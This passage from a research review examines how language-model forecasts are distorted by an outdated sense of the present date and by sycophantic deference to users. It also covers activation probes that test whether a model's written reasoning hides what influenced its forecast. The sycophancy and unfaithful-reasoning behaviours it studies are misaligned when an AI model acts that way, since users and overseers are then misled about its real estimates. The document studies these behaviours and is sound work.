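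In both studies, the model's weights already contained the newer fact, and the right prompt could bring it out. Forecasting events after the cutoff is harder because the model has to allow for changes that its training data doesn't cover. Search can supply the missing news, but the model may not treat it as real. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from early 2026, quotes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro treated news from that year as satire or a test scenario, even with the date in the prompt. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, and a few anecdotes can't show how common such reasoning is. A forecaster that reasoned this way might give real news too little weight, which would look like the under-reaction that EvolveCast was meant to detect.

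### A deadline question

Neither study tested forecasts, so any effect of these mismatches on forecasts is an inference. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested small open models, and Phan and Nguyen asked only about facts. But the possible effect is easy to work out for a question with a deadline.

Suppose a forecaster is asked on 1 December 2026 whether a promised railway line will open by 31 December 2026, and unfinished lines of this kind have a 5% chance of opening in any given month. One month is left, so the forecast should be 5%. A forecaster who thinks it is 1 January 2024 would count 36 months and give a forecast of 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%.

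A model can make a large error by giving even a little weight to an older date. If its answer were a weighted average of these two forecasts, with 10% of the weight on the one for the older date, the answer would be 13%, more than twice the correct figure. The model might still give the right date when asked.

The assumed present also affects how a model interprets a lack of news. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt that sensibly tells models to be more sceptical that an event will happen on schedule if 80% of the expected time has passed without recent news. If the government made its promise in January 2024, 97% of the time has passed by December 2026, so a lack of news is a bad sign. A model that assumes it is still January 2024 would not treat it as one, because the promise would have only just been made.

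An outdated present makes forecasts too high on questions about whether something will happen by a deadline, which could look like optimism or acquiescence. It makes them too low on questions about whether something will last until a deadline. For example, if a minister has a 5% chance of leaving office each month, the chance of staying until the end of 2026 is 95% counting from 1 December 2026 but 16% counting from 1 January 2024. As with optimism, checking whether the probabilities of complementary events sum to 100% would not reveal the problem.

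### Testing the effect of a stated date

Nobody seems to have published a test that changes only the stated date on questions about events after the cutoff. The fake date tests by Eliseev and Seleznev come closest, but they use economic figures from years the models had read about. Li and colleagues used questions from after the cutoff, but they didn't separate the results by how long after the cutoff the events happened. Even if they had, worse results on later events could come from outdated knowledge rather than from the model taking an earlier year to be the present.

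Researchers could test this directly by asking the railway question with three different dates in the prompt. With no other news, the correct forecast is 43% on 1 February 2026, 30% on 1 June and 5% on 1 December. A model whose forecasts fell much less than this would not be fully accounting for the time that had passed. Researchers could also give the date as 1 December and ask two equivalent questions, whether the railway will open "by 31 December 2026" and whether it will open "within the next 30 days". Only the first requires the model to work out how much time is left, so a higher forecast for it would suggest that the model takes the present to be earlier than the stated date.

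Either test would need many questions, because changing the date also changes answers that have nothing to do with time. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy differed between the best and worst dates of 2024 by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics problems, though no date was consistently better. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) compared pairs of dates between 2024 and 2026. Switching from one date to the other typically changed whether 6.6% of answers were right, but moved average accuracy by only 2.3 points. Researchers could measure this noise in forecasts by comparing the answers a model gives for consecutive dates early in the year, when one day should hardly change the answer.

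Anyone interpreting a forecast would also need to see the full prompt. The software that formats a conversation for a model often adds the current date automatically, and none of the eleven evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues checked keeps that date fixed by default. A test that sets a date in the question could therefore give the model two conflicting dates without the researchers noticing.

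## Separating a model's estimate from deference to the user

Users often include their own opinion in a prompt, which can influence the model's forecast. Suppose a model gives a merger a 60% chance of approval, then raises this to 80% when the user says they believe it will go through. The user may know the industry well, in which case a careful forecaster would raise the estimate too. Sycophancy is only the part of the shift that the opinion doesn't justify. Researchers have tried to isolate it by attributing the same opinion to someone else and comparing the shifts. Models often give the user's opinion more weight, but it is harder to show that the extra weight is unjustified.

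### How much an opinion is worth

If a user is right 70% of the time on similar yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is correct, then their "yes" should raise a forecast by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 in log-odds, which takes it from 60% to 78%. If the user is right only half the time, their opinion should not change the forecast. A model that moves from 60% to 80% after hearing the user's opinion has shifted by 0.98 in log-odds, as if the user were right 73% of the time.

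Following users' suggestions can make a model more or less accurate. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) asked four models to predict how 800 unfinished conversations would end, for example whether an online debate would turn into a personal attack. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 45 percentage points when the user suggested the wrong answer and rose by 31 points when the user suggested the right one. Interpolating between these figures implies that suggestions would improve the model's accuracy if users were right more than about 59% of the time. For the other three models, the break-even point was between 48% and 57%.

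### One question with three speakers

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025) compares three versions of a question. The neutral version gives the model a piece of evidence and asks for the probability of an outcome. In the third-party version, someone with a common first name believes the outcome will happen because of that evidence. The user version replaces the name with "I". The rewording in OptimismBench, by contrast, changed whom a scenario was about but gave nobody an opinion.

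Atwell and colleagues use the change in log-odds between versions as their descriptive measure. Suppose a model answers 60% to the neutral version, 68% to the third-party version and 80% to the user version. In log-odds, these are 0.41, 0.75 and 1.39. The third party's opinion moved the answer by 0.35, and changing the speaker to the user moved it by another 0.63. Atwell and colleagues treat the first shift mostly as a response to information and attribute only the second to the user as the source.

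The normative measure compares the answers with what the model's own probabilities imply. In separate prompts, the model gives the outcome's probability without the evidence (the prior), and the probability of the evidence if the outcome happens and if it doesn't (the two likelihoods). Bayes' rule combines these into a posterior, the probability that the outcome should have once the evidence is known:

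posterior = prior × likelihood if it happens / [prior × likelihood if it happens + (1 − prior) × likelihood if it doesn't]

With a prior of 0.40 and likelihoods of 0.60 and 0.30, the posterior is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or 0.57. The neutral answer of 0.60 is off by 0.03, the third-party answer by 0.11 and the user answer by 0.23. Atwell and colleagues take the root mean square of these errors over many questions and report how much an opinion increases it.

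This posterior includes the evidence but gives the opinion no weight. If the speaker is right 60% of the time and has reasons beyond the evidence in the prompt, the opinion multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the posterior becomes 0.67. The third-party answer of 0.68 would then be almost exactly right, and the user answer would be 0.13 too high instead of 0.23. The figures needed to weigh the opinion could come from asking the model how likely the speaker would be to hold it if it were true and if it were false.

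### Shifts in six models

Atwell and colleagues used 500 unfinished conversations and 500 scenarios about whether an action is moral or socially acceptable in a given country. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the evidence for the conversations and the moral scenarios, and the country served as evidence for social acceptability. The table shows the average shifts in log-odds.

| Model | Adding a third party's opinion | Changing the speaker to the user |
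|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Every figure in the last column is significantly above zero, but they vary widely. Attributing the opinion to the user instead of a third party would move a 50% estimate to 76% in Llama 3.2 1B but only to 52% in Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o-mini also responded to opinions, but four fifths of its total shift appeared when the opinion came from a third party. A test without the third-party version would have made GPT-4o-mini look more sycophantic than Phi-4, although the user effect is larger in Phi-4.

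The size of the user effect also depends on the sampling method and the user's wording. Sampling five answers per question instead of taking the single most likely one reduced the effect in Llama 3.2 1B from 1.16 to 0.35. Changing "I believe" to "I'm pretty sure" raised it from 0.62 to 0.86 in Llama 3.2 3B, though a sensible listener may also give more weight to a confident speaker.

### Whether the third party is a fair control

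A user may know more than a stranger called James. Someone asking about a negotiation might be taking part in it, and the model gets James's opinion only second-hand. If users are right 70% of the time and strangers 60%, the user's opinion should shift the model's log-odds by 0.44 more than the stranger's, which is more than the user effect in four of the six models. This objection is weaker for invented moral scenarios, where the user has no inside knowledge. Separate results for each task would therefore help, but the published tables combine them.

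The third-party version may also hint at what the user thinks. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that users who mention only one outside opinion probably lean towards it. Some of the response to James would then be deference to the user, so the last column would understate sycophancy. Adding a second stranger with the opposite opinion would remove the hint.

The neutral version is also a poor baseline because it tells the model to suppose that the evidence is true, whereas the other versions mention the evidence only as the speaker's reason. A model that doubts the speaker may also doubt the evidence, which could explain why a third party's support slightly lowered the two Llama models' answers. Another test presented the evidence as true in all three versions of the conversations, but it didn't fix the problem in the other two tasks. It also changed the question, asking how many times out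 of ten the model would predict the outcome. Four of the six models then shifted further from the neutral to the user version than before, while Mistral 7B didn't move and Llama 3.2 1B moved the other way. The results combine all three tasks, so they can't show how much the presentation of the evidence mattered. Comparing the third-party and user versions avoids this problem because only the speaker changes.

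An opinion also repeats the name of the outcome, and this repetition can affect a model's answer even when nobody endorses the outcome. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) added sentences to multiple-choice questions that models had answered correctly. Merely stating that a wrong option was on the list moved the models towards that option. The shift was between half as large and just as large as the shift from a professor's endorsement. Part of the third-party effect in the table may therefore be a response to repetition, not to anyone's judgment.

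Larger models also give the user more weight than a stranger, but less than a credible source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two GPT-5.6 models (Terra and Luna) on exam questions the models had answered correctly. A false claim changed more answers when it came from the user than from a friend or another person, but an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool had much more influence than the user. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source.

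A user's own claim of expertise may not have the same effect as an outside expert's endorsement. *When Truth Is Overridden (2025)* reports that claimed expertise made little difference, while "I believe" produced much more agreement than "they believe". This suggests that the extra agreement may come from the grammatical person and not from a judgment about what the user knows.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models agree in order to please the user. They told the model in one version that the user would see its answer, and in another that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both. The models could interpret the information about who would see the answer, because they used it correctly in a separate points game. But in both versions they were also told that only factual accuracy counted, which may have suppressed any attempt to please.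 And if post-training rewarded agreement, the resulting habit could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

### When deference reduces the error

The user's opinion had a surprisingly small effect on the normative measure. Before the user gave an opinion, the six models' estimates differed from their own Bayesian posteriors by a root mean square of 0.20 to 0.45. Adding the opinion significantly increased this error only in the two Llama models, by 0.06 and 0.04. When Atwell and colleagues sampled five answers per question, it reduced GPT-4o-mini's error from 0.25 to 0.16.

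Deference can reduce error when a model responds too little to the evidence, as some models may do with news. Suppose the posterior is 0.57 but the model's neutral answer is 0.45. If the user's opinion raises that answer to 0.55, the error falls from 0.12 to 0.02, even though the model has used the evidence no better. Atwell and colleagues describe this as being right for the wrong reason.

They also report that sycophancy increases error when the neutral answer is already too high. This follows from arithmetic, because they measure it in cases where the user's opinion raised the answer further. If the posterior is 0.57 and the neutral answer is 0.60, any higher answer is further from the posterior. When the neutral answer is too low, raising it reduces the error unless the new answer is too high by at least as much as the neutral answer was too low. These groups show how the model's original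 error combines with its shift toward the user's opinion, but they can't confirm that sycophancy harms reasoning.

The speaker's opinion also agrees with the evidence in most of the prompts. GPT-5.1 had instructions to write evidence that made the outcome more likely, and the speaker then predicted that outcome. Deference is therefore most likely to correct a weak response to evidence under these conditions. A user who predicted the opposite would push the same model further from its posterior, so the experiment needs to include opinions on both sides.

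### Calibration and training

Atwell and colleagues first tried to correct the models' probabilities without retraining the models. For tasks with known outcomes, they replaced each stated prior with a value that better matched how often such events happened. They then multiplied the odds of the model's answer by the same factor by which the prior's odds had changed. Correcting only the priors increased the Bayesian error, but correcting the answers as well reduced it.

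Calibrating by multiplying the odds adds the same constant to the log-odds of the neutral answer, the user answer and the Bayesian posterior, so the log-odds distances between them don't change, apart from rounding at 0 and 100%. In the worked example, suppose calibration raises the prior from 0.40 to 0.70. The posterior becomes 0.82 and the user answer 0.93, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.23 to 0.11, but in log-odds it is 1.10 both before and after. The gap in probability shrinks because both answers are now closer to 100%, where the same difference in log-odds is a smaller difference in probability. Calibration also hardly changed the measured user effects.

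Sicilia and colleagues used calibration to predict whether the model's final answer was correct. Their formula accounts for whether the user made a suggestion and how confident the user claimed to be. A reader can use it as a warning that the user's influence has made an answer less reliable, but it doesn't remove that influence.

Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B in two ways. In BayesSFT, they selected the 600 neutral answers closest to the model's own posteriors and trained the model to give those same answers in all three versions. In BayesDPO, they trained the model on pairs of possible answers to prefer the one closer to the posterior. Both methods reduced the Bayesian error.

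| Llama 3.2 1B | Third party's opinion | Changing the speaker to the user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| After BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| After BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

BayesSFT reduced the user effect by 90%, but the model now responded strongly to the third party, so its total deference fell by only a third. With five samples per question, BayesSFT raised the total from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO reduced it to 0.34. An appendix gives BayesSFT's total as 0.03 instead of 0.78, so someone should check these figures before relying on them.

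Training a model to give the same answer with and without an opinion could also teach it to ignore opinions that deserve weight. Shapira and colleagues found signs of this trade-off in other models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's suggestion 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Telling models not to defer to the user made them less responsive to reliable sources too.

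In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 weights that contributed most to agreement with users' false claims. The models then agreed with users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, while their general abilities hardly changed. A model may therefore score low on sycophancy because it resists correction in general.

### Opposite nudges

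Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoid the need for a neutral version by nudging the model in both directions. They add a phrase such as "It is certainly the case" to a yes-or-no question, then replace it with "It is certainly not the case". The score is

S = log₁₀[(share of yes answers when nudged towards yes + τ) / (share when nudged towards no + τ)]

where τ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. If a model answers yes to 60% of questions after the first nudge and 30% after the second, S is log₁₀(2), or 0.30.

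The score depends on which answer the researchers count. In the same example, the model answers no 70% of the time when nudged towards it and 40% when nudged away, which gives a score of 0.24. Subtracting log-odds would give 1.25 whichever answer they counted. The tiny τ can also produce huge scores. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 when the prompt included "consider that it's certainly A" in a choice between two answers, A and B. This implies that it chose A about 93% of the time when nudged towards A and never when nudged away. If it had chosen A on just one of the 500 questions when nudged away, the score would have been 2.7.

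Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on moral judgments, comparisons between two answers, and contested public questions. Most scores were positive, and they generally rose with the speaker's certainty. On the moral judgments, averages ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved slightly against the user on the contested questions. Wording also mattered. When comparing answers, Llama 4 Scout scored 1.83 after a confident command to consider that it was A, but only 0.02 after "Isn't it certainly A?" In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) also found more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions.

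A person's certainty can be evidence even when they give no reasons, so Bhalla and Gligorić go too far in arguing that the nudges contain no evidence and that any response to them must therefore be sycophancy. A model might also understand "consider that it's certainly A" as an instruction to assume A. Without a third-party version, the score can't separate these explanations from deference to the user.

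Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped some of them a little but made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. A longer prompt with ten worked examples worked better. In each example, the model identified the user's suggestion, considered the opposite suggestion, and answered from general knowledge before making a final choice. On the contested questions, this prompt reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score after the most confident nudges from 1.40 to 0.02. It overcorrected Claude Haiku 4.5, which moved further against the user, and Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could still respond to real evidence under this prompt, but Bhalla and Gligorić didn't test this in any other model.

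### Opinions inside instructions

Users often imply a view without stating one, and models often answer in prose without giving a percentage. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure deference in such conversations. They wrote prompts with different attitudes to 349 claims, such as one about the effect of social media on teenagers' mental health. Other language models then estimated the probability that each prompt and each reply seemed to express. For each claim, they fitted the line

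log-odds expressed in the reply = constant + β × log-odds expressed by the user

The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100. Among eight leading models, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from +1 (which could be due to chance) for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A score of 28 means that a reply expressing 50% to a neutral user would express about 65% to a user who seems 90% sure.

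All 18 models tested scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. GLM-5.2's score rose to +70 and Claude Fable 5's to +19. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where the truth of the claim mattered. In one example, a doctor says that a patient is clearly at no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. The same pressure may affect a forecast in a business plan or briefing, even if the model would give a more independent number when asked directly.

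The ranking of models is more reliable than the exact scores. When the two judging models scored separately, one gave instructional scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other, but the ranking hardly changed. Botas and colleagues removed prompts that contained new evidence, but they did not compare the user with another source. They also point out that a model with rigid opinions would score well.

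### Which stage of training adds the deference

Yao and colleagues used matched checkpoints to look for the origin of sycophancy. They tested thirteen models from five families, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at stages from base model to finished assistant. They measured two quantities instead of relying on how often an answer changed. The lead is how far the model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one in log-odds, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead.

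An answer can change only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 2. A base model with a lead of 1 can switch to the suggested answer, but its post-trained version, with a lead of 5, will not. The post-trained model looks more independent, although the suggestion moved it just as far. This was a problem in practice because post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large. A probability forecast shows the push directly, even when it is too small to change the answer.

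Every base model already responded to claims in the prompt, and gave a professor's claim more weight than one from a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Base models and their post-trained versions agreed on which of two sentences moved the estimate more in 196 of 200 cases, which covered ten pairs of sentences on four datasets. Post-training made the differences between sources several times larger in three model families, but not in the Llama family. So this kind of deference starts in the training text, and developers' post-training methods affect its strength.

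Models gave in to objections mostly because of post-training. When the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models usually kept their answer, while post-trained versions abandoned correct answers more often, even when both held them equally firmly. Naming an alternative had a stronger effect than objecting alone. On questions they knew, post-trained models followed "I think the answer is X" 12% to 52% of the time when it came with the question, but 61% to 100% of the time when it came after their answer. The timing of an opinion can therefore matter as much as its content, but these were small models choosing answer letters without first reasoning, so the percentages may not carry over to forecasts by current systems.

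### A procedure for one forecast

Combining these designs can show how much a forecast depends on the user. The steps below use a new conversation for each prompt so that the model's earlier answers can't affect later ones.

1. Ask for the forecast without giving an opinion, and ask separately for the probability that the event won't happen. Averaging the first answer with 100 minus the second removes a constant lean towards the named outcome.
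2. Add the user's opinion that the event will happen, then the opposite opinion in matching words.
3. Repeat both opinions with other speakers, including a stranger and a source with a stated record.
4. Add a guess that carries no information, such as the result of a coin toss.
5. Ask for both outcomes in every version, run each prompt several times, and keep the date, evidence and instructions the same.

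Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass a bill by June. When the prompt includes no opinion, the model gives a 42% chance that it will and, asked separately, a 62% chance that it won't. The second answer implies a 38% chance that it will, so the neutral forecast is the average of the two, 40%. The table gives invented results for the other versions of the prompt, averaged in the same way. The push is half the difference in log-odds between the forecasts made with each of the two opinions.

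| Speaker | Forecast if the speaker expects the bill to pass | Forecast if the speaker expects it to fail | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reporting a coin toss | 43% | 37% | 0.13 |
| Stranger | 46% | 34% | 0.25 |
| User | 55% | 27% | 0.60 |
| Analyst who is right 80% of the time | 68% | 16% | 1.21 |

The coin toss provides no evidence, so the 0.13 shift it causes must come from naming the outcome or from deference to whatever the user mentions. Subtracting this from the user's shift leaves 0.47, which would be the right amount if the user were right 62% of the time. That is reasonable for someone who follows the parliament closely, but too much for someone with no special knowledge. The user's identity adds 0.35 relative to the stranger, but we would need facts about the user to tell how much of this is sycophancy.

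The analyst row tests whether the model can still respond to a good source. Without it, a model that ignored every source would look ideal. If the analyst has information the model lacks, an 80% record should shift the model's log-odds by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The actual shift was 1.08 after subtracting the effect of the coin toss, so the model gave the analyst too little weight.

The report should give the neutral forecast and the range across user opinions, in this case 40% and 27% to 55%. It should also give the variation between repeated runs, because a difference of a few points may be noise. If the midpoint between the forecasts under two opposite opinions, measured in log-odds, is far from the neutral forecast, the opinions do not have equal and opposite effects, and the individual forecasts are more informative than the average shift.

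The neutral forecast may still contain optimism or outdated facts, since these can affect every version in the same way.

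## Reading a forecast from the model's internal activations

All the methods so far work from what a model writes. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained activation probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The probes gave better calibrated probabilities than the model stated. Such a probe can help correct a forecaster's confidence, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has a better estimate than the one it gives, because the probe was trained on the actual outcomes.

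### Building the probe

The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, has 8 billion parameters. Its developer trained it to forecast by rewarding good answers. Each question asks for a short answer, such as the name of a court or a stadium, and usually comes with five news articles. The model reasons in writing, names an answer and gives the probability that it is right. Because the model supplies the outcome itself, it can't be biased towards one named in the question.

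Sarfati and colleagues saved one layer's activations for every token of the prompt and the reasoning. Texts differ in length, so the probe must combine the activations into a fixed number of values. The simplest way is to average them over the tokens. Their preferred version calculates 64 weighted sums of each token's activations with one set of weights and 64 with another. It multiplies every sum in the first set by every sum in the second, then averages each product over the tokens to show which features occur together. A final weighted sum of these averages gives a score z, and the probe's probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

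Another model judged whether the forecaster's answers were correct. Training then adjusted the probe's weights, but not the forecaster's, to reduce a penalty of −ln p for each correct answer and −ln(1 − p) for each wrong one. The probe therefore learned to estimate the chance that the forecaster's answer is right.

They tried three kinds of probe at all 36 layers and seven points in the reasoning, and chose layer 21 and a point near the end. They seem to have chosen these using the same test questions they report results on, which would slightly inflate the probe's reported performance.

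### Comparing the probe with the stated probability

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), they sorted the forecasts into ten bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in a bin and N is the total. Suppose one bin has 600 forecasts with an average confidence of 30%, of which 32% are right, and the other has 400 with an average confidence of 80%, of which 60% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.092.

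The AUROC measures how well a forecaster can tell correct answers from wrong ones, which the ECE doesn't show. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on two general-purpose GLM models.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
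|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The probes were better calibrated than the stated probabilities for all three models. But the probes were trained on thousands of labelled answers, which showed how often each model was right, and nobody had used those labels to correct the stated probabilities. When Eternis-Forecaster stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Replacing 93% with 70% and 75% with 44% would fix much of the error without using the model's activations. It would not change the AUROC, because the forecasts would stay in the same order. Since the probe's AUROC was no higher than that of the stated probability, its better calibration for this model could come entirely from the labels.

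Sarfati and colleagues made this kind of correction in a separate test on competition mathematics. For a model trained to state calibrated confidence, the corrected statements were better calibrated than the probe (ECE of 0.125 versus 0.143), but the probe was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) reports a similar result for an older model, GPT2-XL. Training the model on correct answers made it more accurate than a probe on two of three datasets.

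The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air. Correcting its stated probabilities in this way can't raise their AUROC, so its activations must contain information about correctness that those probabilities don't. The advantage was still 0.11 after Sarfati and colleagues removed forecasts in which the model had written a probability during its reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar check for draft answers left an advantage of 0.055, which could be due to chance.

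### Predicting correctness is not finding a belief

A probe may find information that the stated probability leaves out, but that information need not be the model's own estimate. Suppose a model gives every takeover an 80% chance of approval, but regulators approve only 60%. A probe that can detect takeover questions will learn to output 60%. It will then be perfectly calibrated on these questions even if nothing in the model represents 60%, because the activations only need to encode that the question is about a takeover.

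Eternis-Forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles in its prompt contained the correct answer and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe could learn to recognise articles that seem to settle the question. Probes that used only the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76, so much of what probes detect concerns the question rather than the particular answer.

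Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, which rules out that the probe is only fitting noise, but it could still be detecting which questions are easy. A better control would train a probe on a different model's activations on the same prompts. If that probe predicted Eternis-Forecaster's mistakes equally well, the signal would be about question difficulty.

### Removing and inserting news articles

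Sarfati and colleagues also used the probe to check whether the written reasoning reflects the evidence behind a forecast. They removed one article at a time from 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons, and averaged three forecasts for each prompt. In 460 comparisons the stated probability changed by more than 5 points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt.

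That 23% probably overstates how often the model hides an article's influence. If single forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, two three-forecast averages will differ by more than 5 points over half the time, even if the article had no effect. In those cases, it would be correct for the reasoning to stay the same. The test could also miss real changes, because it measures only the stated probability. If removing an article changed the answer from Paris to Lyon but the model stated 60% for both, the measured change would be zero.

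The change in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in the stated probability, compared with 0.22 for the change in the text. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed. But the comparison favours the probe. The 0.57 includes cases with an inserted article, while the 0.22 covers only removals. The text score also measures how similar the words are, not whether the reasoning has become more or less confident. A fairer test would have another model estimate the confidence from the reasoning alone.

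The probe is still useful as a warning that something changed. But leaving out an influence isn't the same as lying about it, so Sarfati and colleagues go too far in calling the probe a lie detector.

The forecaster disclosed the influence of misleading articles much more often. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one such article for each of 489 questions. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it in 81% of cases, and mentioned the article but resisted it in another 15%. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it in only 12 cases. The difference may be partly because a model can cite an article in its prompt but has no reason to mention one that is missing. Even when a model cites an article, its reasoning could misstate how much the article affected the forecast, for example by presenting the decisive article as a minor detail.

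### Forcing an answer before the reasoning

Forced answering tests whether the reasoning is needed. Sarfati and colleagues gave a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster an empty reasoning section followed by the start of the answer, so it had to answer immediately. They compared the forced answers with those from ten ordinary runs per question.

On 67% of the test questions, the model's immediate answer matched the answer it gave most often after reasoning. The figures for two other sets were 64% and 56%. The model's stated confidence before and after reasoning was also closely correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model reached the correct answer after reasoning 4% of the time and the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

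Most of these forecasts can therefore be predicted before the model writes any reasoning. The share may be higher than 67%, because two sets of ordinary runs would sometimes differ in their most common answer too. But a match doesn't prove that the reasoning had no influence, since it might reach the same answer from the same articles. Replacing the model's reasoning with an argument for another answer would test this. If the forecast changed to match the new argument, that would show that the written reasoning can affect the forecast, even though it usually confirms the first answer.

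The immediate answers also show when reasoning might help. Sarfati and colleagues divided the questions into thirds by how widely the model spread its probability over possible answers. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56% where the spread was narrowest, from 35% to 39% in the middle and from 9% to 13% where it was widest. In that last third, only 5% of the prompts contained the correct answer. Skipping the reasoning when the model's probability was concentrated on one answer reduced the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47%, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

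Reasoning matters more when the answer can be worked out. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which multiple-choice answer a model would eventually give, whether or not it was correct. On general knowledge questions, probes and forced early answers predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice long before another model could by reading its written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. A forecasting question can be just as hard, but often because it depends on a missing fact that more reasoning can't supply.

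These probes are also better evidence about the model because they are trained to predict the answer it will give. A probe can therefore be accurate even when the model is wrong.

### Looking for truth without labels

An older line of research tried to avoid labels altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to one. They paired each question with "Yes" and with "No", and searched the activations for a direction that gave the two versions opposite values. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the two versions, the search minimises the average of

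[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises pairs that don't sum to one. The second discourages answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. Answers of 90% and 20% score 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. This scoring suits settled facts but not open forecasts, because a sensible 60% and 40% score 0.16, worse than an unjustified 100% and 0%.

Like Skew in OptimismBench, the rule can't detect optimism, so a direction that represented good news could satisfy the rule perfectly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, made the general criticism that the search may find a feature other than knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that this can happen because the method removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, which is the wording, and then assumes that the next most prominent one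 is truth. If every prompt included one person's opinion, the search might find what that person would say.

Even with labels, a probe may not work on statements unlike those it was trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In some early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly but misclassified nearly every negated statement. Probes in the middle layers worked on negated statements too. Probes trained on simple facts were much less reliable when the model had to count or calculate, so a truth direction found this way may be a poor guide to a forecast that combines several pieces of evidence.

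The trained model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes separated the two perfectly on one dataset with Llama 3.1 8B, but reached AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58 when the model's weights were replaced with random numbers. The probes therefore could not have created the distinction themselves. It is still unclear whether the distinction reflects truth, what people usually say, or what the model is about to output.

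Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, show that a truth probe's output can depend on the role given to the model. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for uncontroversial statements, with no role assigned, then told the model to respond as an American liberal or conservative. The probes still worked well on ordinary facts. For controversial claims that liberals usually endorse, the median probability of truth that one probe assigned was 86% without a role, 98% with the liberal role, and well below 50% with the conservative role. A probe trained on neutral prompts may therefore show what the current character would assert. If a forecasting prompt assigns a role, researchers should train and test the probe under that role too.

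### Political lean, sycophancy and optimism

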